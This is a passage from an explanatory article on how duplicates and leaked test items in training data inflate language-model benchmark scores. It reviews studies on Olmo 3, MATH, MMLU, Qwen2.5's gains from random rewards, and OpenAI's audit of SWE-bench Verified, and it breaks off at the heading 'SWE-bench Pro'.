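The researchers also ran the filters that developers have disclosed, including the rules for GPT-3 and GPT-4, on the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. The figure is low partly because the Allen Institute had already run a 13-word filter on the data, which should have removed most of the copies that such filters catch best. It is still a fair measure of how little a second filter of the same kind would add.

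The ZebraLogic copies are the most embarrassing finding for the Allen Institute, which had reported Olmo 3's score on that benchmark, but they raised the score less than one might expect. The model scored 18% after its first round of fine-tuning, 28.4% after a second round and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the data for the second round, so they attribute that gain of 10.4 points to better logical reasoning. They think the last 4.5 points probably came from training on the puzzles themselves. Olmo 3 had trained on about half the test, and if it had memorised every copied puzzle it would have scored at least 49.5%, well above its actual 32.9%.

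### How far to trust the judge

The figures for MBPP and Codeforces depend on the language model's judgments. To check them, the researchers labelled a sample of pairs by hand and had the model judge each pair ten times. For Codeforces, the model missed 30.4% of the cases in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, but it never classified an unrelated pair as a duplicate. For MBPP, it missed 16.5% of the special cases and classified 4.5% of unrelated pairs as duplicates.

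Missed duplicates and the 99% of pretraining data left unsearched both make the reported figures too low. False alarms can inflate the figures more than their low rate suggests, because each question is compared with 100 texts. With an error rate of 4.5% and independent errors, 99% of MBPP questions would have at least one false duplicate among 100 unrelated texts. The MBPP finding still holds, because about 90% of its questions already had a duplicate when the researchers looked only at the closest match.

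The Codeforces figure is less secure. It falls from 76% to 28% if only the closest match is counted. The check on unrelated pairs covered just 23, too few to rule out an error rate of 1%. At that rate, about 63% of problems would get a false duplicate by chance. The researchers reduced the risk by having a model recheck selected matches. This left 1,150 confirmed pairs, about two and a half per problem, so a modest number of mistakes could change the figure noticeably.

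People can also disagree about what counts as a duplicate. Under the instructions for the second check, a training problem counted if it gave an important insight into the algorithm needed for much of the test problem. The researchers classified 63% of the confirmed Codeforces pairs, and 43% of a sample of the MBPP pairs, as different problem statements that called for the same algorithm. Only about 27% of the Codeforces pairs were near-verbatim copies, paraphrases or translations.

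One MBPP question, for example, asks for the stretch of a string of 0s and 1s in which the zeros most outnumber the ones. The matching training exercise asks for the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The problems are the same if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but the solver has to notice that. Programming courses also teach the standard method for finding the largest sum, so training on this exercise is closer to learning algebra from a textbook than to seeing the exam in advance. The rewritten exercise about nested lists, by contrast, doesn't require the solver to notice any such equivalence.

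### What training on duplicates does

Finding a duplicate does not show that the duplicate raised the model's score. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. If the model had only memorised answers, its score would rise on the half it had trained on ("seen") but not on the other half ("unseen"). They also tested it on a related benchmark to check whether any generalisation was shallow.

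They did this with three benchmarks, using exact duplicates in some runs and reworded or restructured ones in others. From MuSR they used the murder mysteries, which a program had built, each from a tree of facts about two suspects. A language model wrote a new story from the same tree, or from a version that changed some facts about the innocent suspect. The fine-tuning data also contained worked solutions. For the mysteries in the table, these came from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model.

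| Benchmark | Training | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66.0% | 66.0% | 28.3% (TrueDetective) |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | None | 36.9% | 36.9% | 50.1% (ARC Challenge) |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
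| MBPP | None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% (HumanEval) |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

*Scores before training are for both halves together.*

The MuSR results fit the near-copy version of the contamination objection very well. The score rose by about 20 points on mysteries the model had seen and by as much on those it had not, so the model had learned how to solve this kind of puzzle and not just the answers. The quality of the worked solutions also mattered, since Olmo 3 reached only 81–83% when they came from GPT-4.1 mini, which is worse at the mysteries than Opus 4.5. The score hardly changed on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles.

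TrueDetective is a poor control, though. Its puzzles offer four or five possible answers, so Olmo 3's starting score of 28.3% was close to the 20–25% expected from guessing. If the puzzles were far too hard for the model, it could have become somewhat better at deduction without solving more of them. The flat score is therefore weak evidence that the skill did not transfer.

On ZebraLogic, exact copies of the puzzles raised scores, even on unseen puzzles, but semantic duplicates helped little. Paraphrased puzzles raised the score by about two points on the seen half and not at all on the unseen half. Puzzles that also had shuffled clues and replaced categories lowered the score by almost nine points. The steady score on ARC Challenge is weak evidence about transfer, because its school science questions have little in common with logic grids.

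The MBPP results indicate that the gains are not always shallow. Training on semantic duplicates raised the score on unseen MBPP problems by 7.2 points and the score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, by 11.7. The researchers suggest that the model had to learn something more general because their rewritten exercises were varied and of high quality. They also warn that the MBPP scores are noisy. Training on exact duplicates mostly improved performance on seen problems, and it lowered the HumanEval score by six points.

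So only one of the three benchmarks showed a large gain from semantic duplicates that was confined to that benchmark, and its control was close to chance. The experiments show that practice on near copies can greatly raise scores on unseen questions, but they are much less clear about how far such practice carries over to other tests.

### Duplicates at a realistic rate

A model trained almost entirely on imitations of a test will get better at it. In real training data, duplicates of test questions are only a small fraction of the text, so the researchers estimated that fraction. For each MBPP question, they sampled 100 texts from the 0.1% of the training data most similar to it, and on average 40 were duplicates. That implies a rate of 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 duplicates of each question per 10,000 training examples.

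They then built a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples that included 500 semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR mysteries. A second set had ordinary examples in place of the duplicates. They trained three small models on each set and compared the scores on the other 125 mysteries, which the models had not seen in any form. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 62.4% with the duplicates and 51.0% without. Qwen3 8B scored 68.9% and 59.0%, and Qwen3.5 9B scored 74.7% and 63.3%. The duplicates raised scores by 10 to 11 points on unseen questions and by 13 to 17 points on the questions they duplicated.

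An abstract titled *soft contamination* on the website of Gavin Leech, one of the researchers, gives a larger gain on unseen questions, 13–19 points. That gain appears to be measured against the same models before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning also raised scores by up to eight points, so the smaller figures are the better estimate of what the duplicates added.

The result for Olmo 3 is weaker evidence than the final gap suggests. After five passes, the duplicates had made no difference to its score on unseen mysteries. Between the fifth and tenth passes, the model without duplicates dropped from 57.4% to 51.0%, which accounts for more than half of the final gap. Qwen3.5 is a better example because the model with duplicates was already 12.6 points ahead after five passes. In the February version of the study, which used Olmo 3 and Qwen3, the researchers acknowledged that the evidence for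 gains on unseen questions was mixed.

"Realistic" also needs qualifying. The rate of 4 in 10,000 comes from beginners' programming exercises, which people often post online, and the researchers applied it to a benchmark with no duplicates in Olmo 3's data. For Codeforces, they found only a few duplicates per problem among 350 million texts. They also trained the models on the duplicates ten times, at the very end of training. Copies from early in pretraining may have much less effect, since *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports that models can forget even heavily repeated test items if enough other text follows.

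All of these models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Spiesberger and colleagues expect the training data of frontier models to contain more duplicates, because there is more of it and because developers now often produce rewordings on purpose. But larger models may learn more general lessons from the same examples, and this study cannot show which effect is stronger. The researchers conclude that an unknown part of the rise in benchmark scores comes from training on duplicates of test questions. They stress that the rise is not illusory, and warn against reading their work as a debunking of language models. Their evidence also does not suggest that Olmo 3 is worse than other models, since they could search its data only because the Allen Institute had published it.

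### Whether covering every common task is enough

Some developers openly train for coverage. The K2-Horizon team generated 259 million programming tasks by combining 1,304 standard algorithms with snippets of real code and random variations in difficulty, style and subject. Its largest model scored 93.8% on MBPP. The team's filter found matches for MBPP+, an extended version of the benchmark, in only 24 documents. With so many tasks built from standard algorithms, thousands of them very likely do the same job as some MBPP exercise, even though nobody copied the test.

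Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that contamination may not matter, because a model trained on every common task would be useful whether or not it could handle unfamiliar ones. They accept covering common tasks as a legitimate aim, but they want developers to say openly that they are pursuing it, because people usually read a benchmark score as a sign of how a model will do on new problems. They also doubt that even perfect coverage of known tasks would be equivalent to real generalisation.

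The objection is strong for routine work. A company that needs nested lists flattened loses nothing if the model was trained on a thousand similar exercises. But a high score obtained this way is evidence only of how the model will do on tasks that the training data covers as densely as it covers the test. *Benchmark Shadows* (2026) uses its title phrase for cases where a model's score on a targeted test rises more than its broader ability justifies, even without direct contamination.

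The difference between coverage and generalisation should be clearest on tasks that didn't exist until recently, such as applying a new law or using a programming language released last month. A model that depends on coverage needs somebody to produce training examples first, whereas one that generalises can start from the text of the law or the language's manual.

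## Experiments that add test questions to training

Most experiments that contaminate a model on purpose add exact copies of test questions during pretraining. Researchers train two models that differ only in whether the training data includes the questions, and compare their scores. Spiesberger and colleagues instead contaminated Olmo 3 during fine-tuning.

The design resembles a drug trial that compares several doses. If *A*(*R*) is a model's accuracy on questions that appeared *R* times in its training data, the effect of the dose is

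Δ(*R*) = *A*(*R*) − *A*(0).

Two training runs can end with different scores by chance, so a single comparison is weak evidence that adding test questions raised the score. The evidence is much stronger if the score climbs as the number of copies grows. Researchers can also keep the number of copies fixed and vary the size of the model, the amount of other text or when the copies appear in training. Since Δ alone does not show whether a gain is false, some researchers also test the models on clean questions.

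### How scores rise with the number of copies

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems and worked solutions from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies. With 10 copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as models trained without the test problems, which solved almost none of them. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies.

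The researchers then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, and the contaminated models again solved almost none. The models had stored answers and learned no mathematics they could use elsewhere. They were probably too small to do more than memorize, since a model that cannot do competition mathematics has no skill that training on copies of the problems could improve.

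The amounts of test data added were also very large. The MATH test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the 6.9 billion tokens in the largest model's training data and about a fifth of the smallest model's.

Accuracy is a coarse measure, however, and the penalty for failing to predict the test solutions fell after a single copy. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

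*L*(*C*, *R*) = *E*(*R*) + *C*₀(*R*) · *C*^(−α(*R*)),

where *C* is the amount of computation and *E* is the penalty that would remain with unlimited computation. They estimated *E* at 3.594 for clean data and 0.0347 for 316 copies. That is roughly the difference between giving the correct next token a 3% probability and a 97% probability. Almost every model that had seen even one copy did better than 3.594, so the researchers suggest that one copy can be worth more than infinite computation. This is true only if the curve for such tiny models also holds for very large ones, which is doubtful.

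Recitation was fragile. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but only halved the scores of lightly contaminated ones. A model that is reciting has to get every token right. With a 99% chance on each token, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. A model that understands the method can recover from an unexpected word by finishing the step differently.

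In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) tested larger models, of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on translation. They removed the test sentences that were already in the training data and trained a clean model of each size. To save computation, they started each contaminated run from a partly trained clean model and added 1, 10 or 100 copies of the test. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation.

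Contamination raised scores by up to about 9 BLEU points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger. The researchers also tested the models on the next year's edition of the test, which was not in the training data. Gains on the contaminated edition were up to 26 points larger than gains on the clean one, so in those cases little of the improvement came from better translation. Adding only the original sentences, or only their translations, had a much smaller and less consistent effect.

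Adding 100 copies of the test questions did not improve results for Yoruba, Wolof and Acehnese, which the researchers had left out of the rest of the training data. A model apparently needs other training text in a language before it can memorise translations from it.

In *Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026), the number of exposures stays fixed and the training objective changes. The objective is

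*L* = (1 − α)*L*ₛₜₐₙ + α*L*ₘₑₘ,

where *L*ₛₜₐₙ is the ordinary prediction penalty and *L*ₘₑₘ is a version that pushes the model harder towards near-certain predictions. For each of five benchmarks, Zhang and Emami put 50 questions into the training data and held back 950. As they raised α from 0 to 1, accuracy on the 50 questions rose by about 10 points on average for the smallest model, with 82 million parameters, and by about 21 for the largest, with 27 billion. Accuracy on the other questions hardly moved.

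This shows that a model can memorise more without getting better or worse at unfamiliar questions. The experiment is weaker evidence about the influence of model size. Within one family of models, a hundredfold increase in parameters raised the average effect only from 17 to 21 points, and a 1.1-billion-parameter model from another family showed a smaller effect than one with 250 million. Developers don't normally train with this objective, so the experiment cannot show how much a particular leak would raise a commercial model's score.

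### How models forget test questions

Sebastian Bordt and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*. They divided questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into groups, inserted each group into the training data a different number of times, and kept 10,000 questions out entirely. This let them measure the effect of different numbers of repetitions within a single model. They trained the models in the table on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla after the model that popularized it.

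| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

This agrees with the other studies, but the effect shrank when the researchers trained the smallest model on more text. Twelve copies of a question raised scores by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio and had no measurable effect at 15 times the ratio. In another run, they inserted all the copies early and then continued training on fresh text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of further text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same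 pattern of forgetting, although 144 copies still had a statistically significant effect after the same amount of further training.

Larger models also forget test questions they were trained on. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, and trained it on four copies of four benchmarks, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. When they resumed normal training, 87% of the gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

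One cause is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If γᵢ is the size of step *i* and λ is the strength of the decay, the share of an update made at step *t*₁ that survives directly to step *t*₂ is

*w* = ∏(1 − γᵢλ), for *i* from *t*₁ + 1 to *t*₂.

In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts, so the researchers used it to estimate forgetting in larger models. They estimated that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from Meta, the first 10%.

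### When contamination lasts

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers trained their models on very different amounts of text relative to their size. *The Contamination Paradox* attributes the difference to a model's capacity to memorise a test and how much doing so reduces its overall training penalty. More parameters increase that capacity. With more text, memorising the test reduces the penalty less because the test is a smaller share of the training text.

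In the translation study, Kocyigit and colleagues gave both models the same 325 billion tokens, which is twice the Chinchilla ratio for the 8-billion-parameter model but 16 times the ratio for the smaller one. Having less text per parameter may partly explain why the larger model gained more from contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that extra fresh text weakened the effect of contamination, although their main experiments stopped at the Chinchilla ratio.

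The effect of contamination also depends on when it occurs in training. In one translation run, an early burst raised the score by about 70 BLEU points, but the gain fell to about 40 after some 100,000 further steps. Later bursts had smaller peaks but left larger gains at the end of training. Copies spread evenly through training had the most lasting effect, and Bordt and colleagues found the same for their multiple-choice questions. This is also the most realistic case, because developers usually shuffle their data. Forgetting also depends on the later training text being new. When Bordt and colleagues kept reusing the same 100 million tokens, the benefit of contamination levelled off above zero.

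The number of copies needed to raise a score depends on the type of question. On multiple-choice tests, four copies can make a clear difference because the model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. MATH requires the model to write out a solution, and scores on it rose sharply at around 100 copies.

A few copies of a test question early in a long pretraining run probably have little effect on test scores. Many copies spread throughout the run can have a large effect, as can a few near the end, when little new text follows. However, Bordt and colleagues did not test reworded questions, and they note that their models were smaller than those in which other researchers had found that training on reworded questions had an effect.

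### Training on the test task

A developer can also prepare a model for a test without using any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". The phrase covers any use of knowledge about the evaluation during training, such as adding practice questions in the same format. They do not consider it malpractice, but it makes comparisons between two models unfair if only one was trained this way.

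One study fine-tuned every model on the same practice material before testing it, so that all the models were equally prepared. Without this adjustment, newer models scored higher on MMLU than older models pretrained with the same amount of computation. With it, old and new models followed the same trend. High MMLU accuracy had also seemed to emerge suddenly in large models, but after the adjustment accuracy began to rise at much smaller sizes.

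This supports a moderate form of the near-copy objection. Some of the apparent progress in training methods came from better preparation for the test, but models trained with more computation still scored higher after the same preparation.

### Random rewards and Qwen2.5

In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model's score rose even though its training gave it no information about which answers were right. They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, by 29.1 points. Rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding incorrect answers by 24.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random or incorrect rewards, or got worse.

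Random rewards should push a model towards and away from each answer equally often. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm that limits how far a token's probability can move in one update. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 then has limits of 0.68 and 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1. Training can therefore correct a fall in the token's probability but never a rise, so tokens the model already favours become even more probable. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, so it does not get this boost.

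Random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. The dispute is whether the model was recalling answers or using a skill.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found strong evidence that Qwen had memorised the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen wrote the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. One question was cut off after asking how many whole numbers greater than 1 met some condition. A general-purpose Qwen2.5 model supplied the missing condition, which concerned powers of 2, and the correct answer. On LiveMathBench, a test released in May 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions.

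The researchers also trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. They concluded that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

Shao and colleagues favour the explanation that training brought out a skill. Qwen often writes Python code while solving a mathematics problem, even though it cannot run the code. It solved 60.9% of problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with random and other uninformative rewards increased the share of answers with code from 65% to more than 90%. Prompting the model to use code also raised its score.

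Using code more often cannot explain the whole gain, though. With code in 65% of answers, those two accuracies give an overall score of 49.4%, the model's starting score. If the model used code in every answer with the same accuracy, it would score 60.9%. That is a gain of 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. The rest would have to come from more accurate answers, with or without code.

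*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same research team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over its default prompt, without any training. Wu and colleagues also found that the base model did much better without its standard chat format. Much of the apparent gain from training may therefore have come from correcting a poor starting setup. These results don't show whether the better setup helped the model use a skill or recall memorized answers.

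Contamination best explains the difference between old and new tests. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, but uninformative rewards changed the 2025 score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. A general improvement in skill should have raised both scores. Qwen could also complete some 2024 questions when shown 60% of each question's text, but none from 2025.

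The case for memorisation is much weaker for MinervaMath, another mathematics benchmark. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, list it with MATH-500 as a test on which uninformative rewards had the largest effect. Yet in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen could complete only one of its 272 questions when given the first 60% of the question. The answers may still have leaked in another form.

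The arithmetic experiment is also inconclusive. Wu and colleagues estimate that Qwen typically gave its tokens a probability of about 0.5 on the harder arithmetic problems, so clipping would not have helped even if it usually strengthens a skill. A better test would use new problems that the model can already solve with confidence.

Yan and colleagues looked for memorisation inside the network. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen became more certain of the answers to MATH-500 but worse at predicting the text of the questions. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. The researchers traced the effect to a few middle layers and could strengthen or weaken it by changing particular components there. But they counted a question as leaked whenever Qwen answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards, which assumes part of what they set out to show. They also found small gains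 on LiveMathBench, which they attribute to formatting and existing abilities.

The best evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation came in October 2026, in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers applied random rewards to OLMo 2 at different points in its pretraining and tested it on newly generated arithmetic problems. Random rewards did little early on, but some runs improved greatly after OLMo 2's developers had switched to selected, task-focused data near the end of pretraining. In one experiment, the training prompts asked the model to solve a mathematics problem but gave random tokens in place of the problem. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on the real problems. Without the request, no run exceeded 23%.

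The model could not have recalled an answer to a string of random tokens. But the best runs show a larger effect than usual. In a related experiment, one run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. The timing is also consistent with the objection that the model trained on near-copies of the test questions, since the task-focused data may have given it practice at this type of problem.

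*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the question as open. It also covers a third explanation, that stronger models benefit because random rewards reinforce fewer of their mistakes. Most plausibly, Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500 and also had skills that its default setup did not bring out, and random rewards strengthened both. Whether the 21-point gain came from memorisation or existing skills, it was not evidence that the model had learned new mathematics.

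### From small models to frontier models

None of the controlled pretraining experiments used a frontier model, and their numerical thresholds probably do not carry over to frontier models. The models of Schaeffer and colleagues had at most 344 million parameters. A hundred copies of MATH would make up 2% of the largest one's training data but less than 0.001% of 15 trillion tokens, the amount reported for Llama 3 70B. The smaller share suggests a weaker effect, but larger models also tend to memorise from fewer copies, and nobody has published a matched experiment that measures the net effect in frontier models.

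Forgetting may also protect the largest models less than smaller ones. Training on 15 trillion tokens gives a 70-billion-parameter model almost 11 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, but gives a 405-billion-parameter model less than twice that ratio. Bordt and colleagues studied only pretraining, whereas frontier labs follow it with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Much less new text follows a test question that enters at those stages.

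The qualitative lessons are safer to apply to large models. Repeated and late exposure should still matter more than a single early copy, and a higher score on an old benchmark after reinforcement learning could still come from memory or a better format. But a frontier model that can already solve most of a test has less to gain from seeing the answers. If it would get 90% unaided, even a complete leak could add only 10 points. The tiny models that memorised MATH could solve almost none of it unaided, so nearly all of their score came from the leak.

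## Testing closed models for remembered answers

Outsiders cannot search a closed model's training data, so researchers look for traces of test questions in what the model writes. They ask it to restore missing parts of a question, to recall a solution from a few details, or to answer at once without reasoning. These probes mostly show whether a model has seen an answer, not whether it used the answer during the test or could have solved the task without it. A score overstates a model's ability only on tasks the model could not have solved otherwise.

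### Filling in the blanks

In March 2026, Reddy M and Karmakar gave fill-in tests to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, using the same 513 MMLU questions they had searched for on the web. In one test, they showed the model a question with a wrong option hidden, told it which option was right, and asked for the hidden text. In the other, they removed the longest significant word from the question. They counted a question as memorised if the model recovered at least half the words of the option or the exact missing word. On average, 72.5% of the questions met this standard.

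This figure greatly overstates how much the models memorised. The researchers put the chance of guessing the missing word at about 0.002%, roughly the odds of picking it blindly from a list of 50,000. But anyone who knows some chemistry can complete "Plants absorb carbon ____ from the air" without having seen the sentence. Wrong options can be predictable too, especially when they are numbers in a series. The experiment had no control set of newly written questions, which would have shown how often the models could guess. The models reproduced a whole wrong option word for word only 14.2% of the time.

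A programming example shows how much a control can matter. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites research in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for tasks in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with up to 53% for projects outside it.

One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, never reproduced an option or a missing word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%. It answered only 29.2% of a separate set of four-option questions correctly, barely better than guessing, while the other models scored 53–83%. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that it had memorised the ideas in the questions but not their wording. A simpler explanation is that the software that read its answers was faulty. DeepSeek-R1 writes at length before answering, and a long text can share many words with an option without matching it.

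GPT-4o rewrote the 100 questions in the separate set to refer to key people and things indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. The paper's breakdown by subject shows a fall of 11.5 points instead of 7, but the two averages should agree because the subjects had almost equal numbers of questions. Indirect wording can also make a question harder for a model that has never seen it.

### Cutting off the reasoning

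In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) made models answer mathematics problems without writing any working. A model that has to calculate should then do badly, but one that remembers the answer can still give it. Some models can do several steps internally, so the researchers also tested the models on versions of the problems that had new numbers and a new story but needed the same steps. A higher score on the originals suggests that a model remembered answers.

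They first tried this on models whose developers had disclosed some of the training questions, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and later on closed models.

| Model and questions | Working allowed | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K questions from its training data | Yes | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH questions from its training data | No | 49.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K (released after its cut-off) | No | 23.3% | 22.2% |
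| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | No | 38.0% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.1, MATH-500 | No | 39.6% | 37.6% |

GSM8K and GSM1K are both sets of school word problems. The small gap on GSM1K indicates that new numbers do not by themselves make such problems harder. The method also works on reworded questions, which string searches miss. When the researchers reworded the MATH questions but kept the numbers, Qwen still scored 43.1%.

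To express the strength of the evidence, the researchers convert the *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the model had no memory of the questions, into a score they call contamination confidence:

*C* = *B* / (*B* + 1), where *B* = 1 / (−e *p* ln *p*).

A *p*-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, gives a *B* of about 2.5 and a *C* of 0.71. On MATH-500, *C* is 0.984 for GPT-4o and 0.549 for GPT-5.1, where 0.5 means no evidence. The name is misleading, because *C* is the highest probability of contamination that the data could justify, starting from even odds.

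GPT-5.1's result does not rule out that it remembered answers. On MATH-500, another open-weight model, Qwen3, got a *C* of only 0.715 when the researchers used the accuracy of its written answers, but above 0.998 when they used the probabilities it assigned to the right answers. They could not get those probabilities for the GPT models, so they could have missed the same amount of memorization there. Lan and colleagues say they are making no claim about GPT-5.1's training data. Any model that has learned a routine that works with new numbers also passes the test, so the method cannot test the near-copy version of the contamination objection.

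Lan and colleagues stress that written reasoning hides contamination, but their table also indicates that Qwen did not need remembered answers to solve the problems. Qwen had trained on the GSM8K questions and answers. Without written reasoning, it did better on reworded versions of the questions than on altered ones, so it could use the answers from its training. With written reasoning, it still solved 96.2% of the altered problems, whose answers it could not have memorised.

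Anthropic used a similar check for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the model scored 86.9% with web search and 24.0% without search tools or a separate reasoning stage. Some of the answers it gave without them contained long deductions. Only 15.1% of the short answers were right, and Anthropic considers this figure a better upper limit on what the model had memorised.

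### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For about a year and a half, AI developers routinely reported their models' scores on it. Each task gives the model a real bug report or feature request and the project's code from before a programmer dealt with it. The model changes the code, and a program runs hidden tests, most of which the original programmers wrote for their own solution. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks and rejected those that looked unfair. The reports and solutions are public.

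OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining tasks were faulty or too hard.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach based on what a model had revealed. Another model judged how much new information about the task each reply contained. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

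GPT-5 had access to the reference solution and could have revealed too much of it, so OpenAI used another judge to check the strongest cases. These examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI published no count, so the examples do not show how much of the benchmark had leaked.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts revealed each bug report to a model a little at a time and noted any correct details it supplied before they appeared. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, but that includes naming the right file or function, which a model can sometimes infer. Recall of actual lines from the solution or details from the tests, which is harder to explain as inference, occurred on more than 18% of tasks.

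OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. For example, a program could pass one task only if it contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

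The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Applying the 59.4% to all 500 tasks would be wrong, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model found difficult. The true share of faulty tasks could still be above 16.4%, since nobody audited the other 362. Tests that accept wrong solutions would be more likely to turn up there, because models pass them easily.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required adding a new setting to Django, a widely used web framework, but the task description did not clearly ask for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced a setting with that name in about version 4.1. This is in Django's public release notes, so the model may have remembered the documentation rather than the benchmark's solution. Such knowledge would be useful in everyday work, but in this test it let the model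 meet a requirement that it had no fair way to discover.

### What a score of 80.9% means

Faulty tests lower a score by rejecting good work, while remembered answers raise it. Let *f* be the share of faulty tasks, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound ones and *r* its accuracy on the faulty ones. The score is

*S* = (1 − *f*)*a* + *fr*.

When *S* is 80.9% and *f* is 16.4%, *a* depends heavily on *r*. A model that failed every faulty task must have solved 96.8% of the 418 other tasks. If it solved 31 of the faulty tasks, it solved 89.4% of the others, and if it solved all 82, it solved 77.2% of the others. Remembered answers could also have helped on the other tasks, so these figures may overstate what the model could do unaided.

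A capable model can solve a fair task without remembering the answer, but if a task has an unstated requirement, memory may be the only reliable way to pass. As models come close to solving all the fair tasks, further gains increasingly depend on having seen the test material before.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, but no model could score above 83.6% if all 82 tasks were impossible. The model must therefore have solved at least 51 of the 82. It may have remembered the requirements, or been better at guessing what the original programmers would have done. Some of the tasks may also have been more solvable than the reviewers thought.

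### SWE-bench Pro

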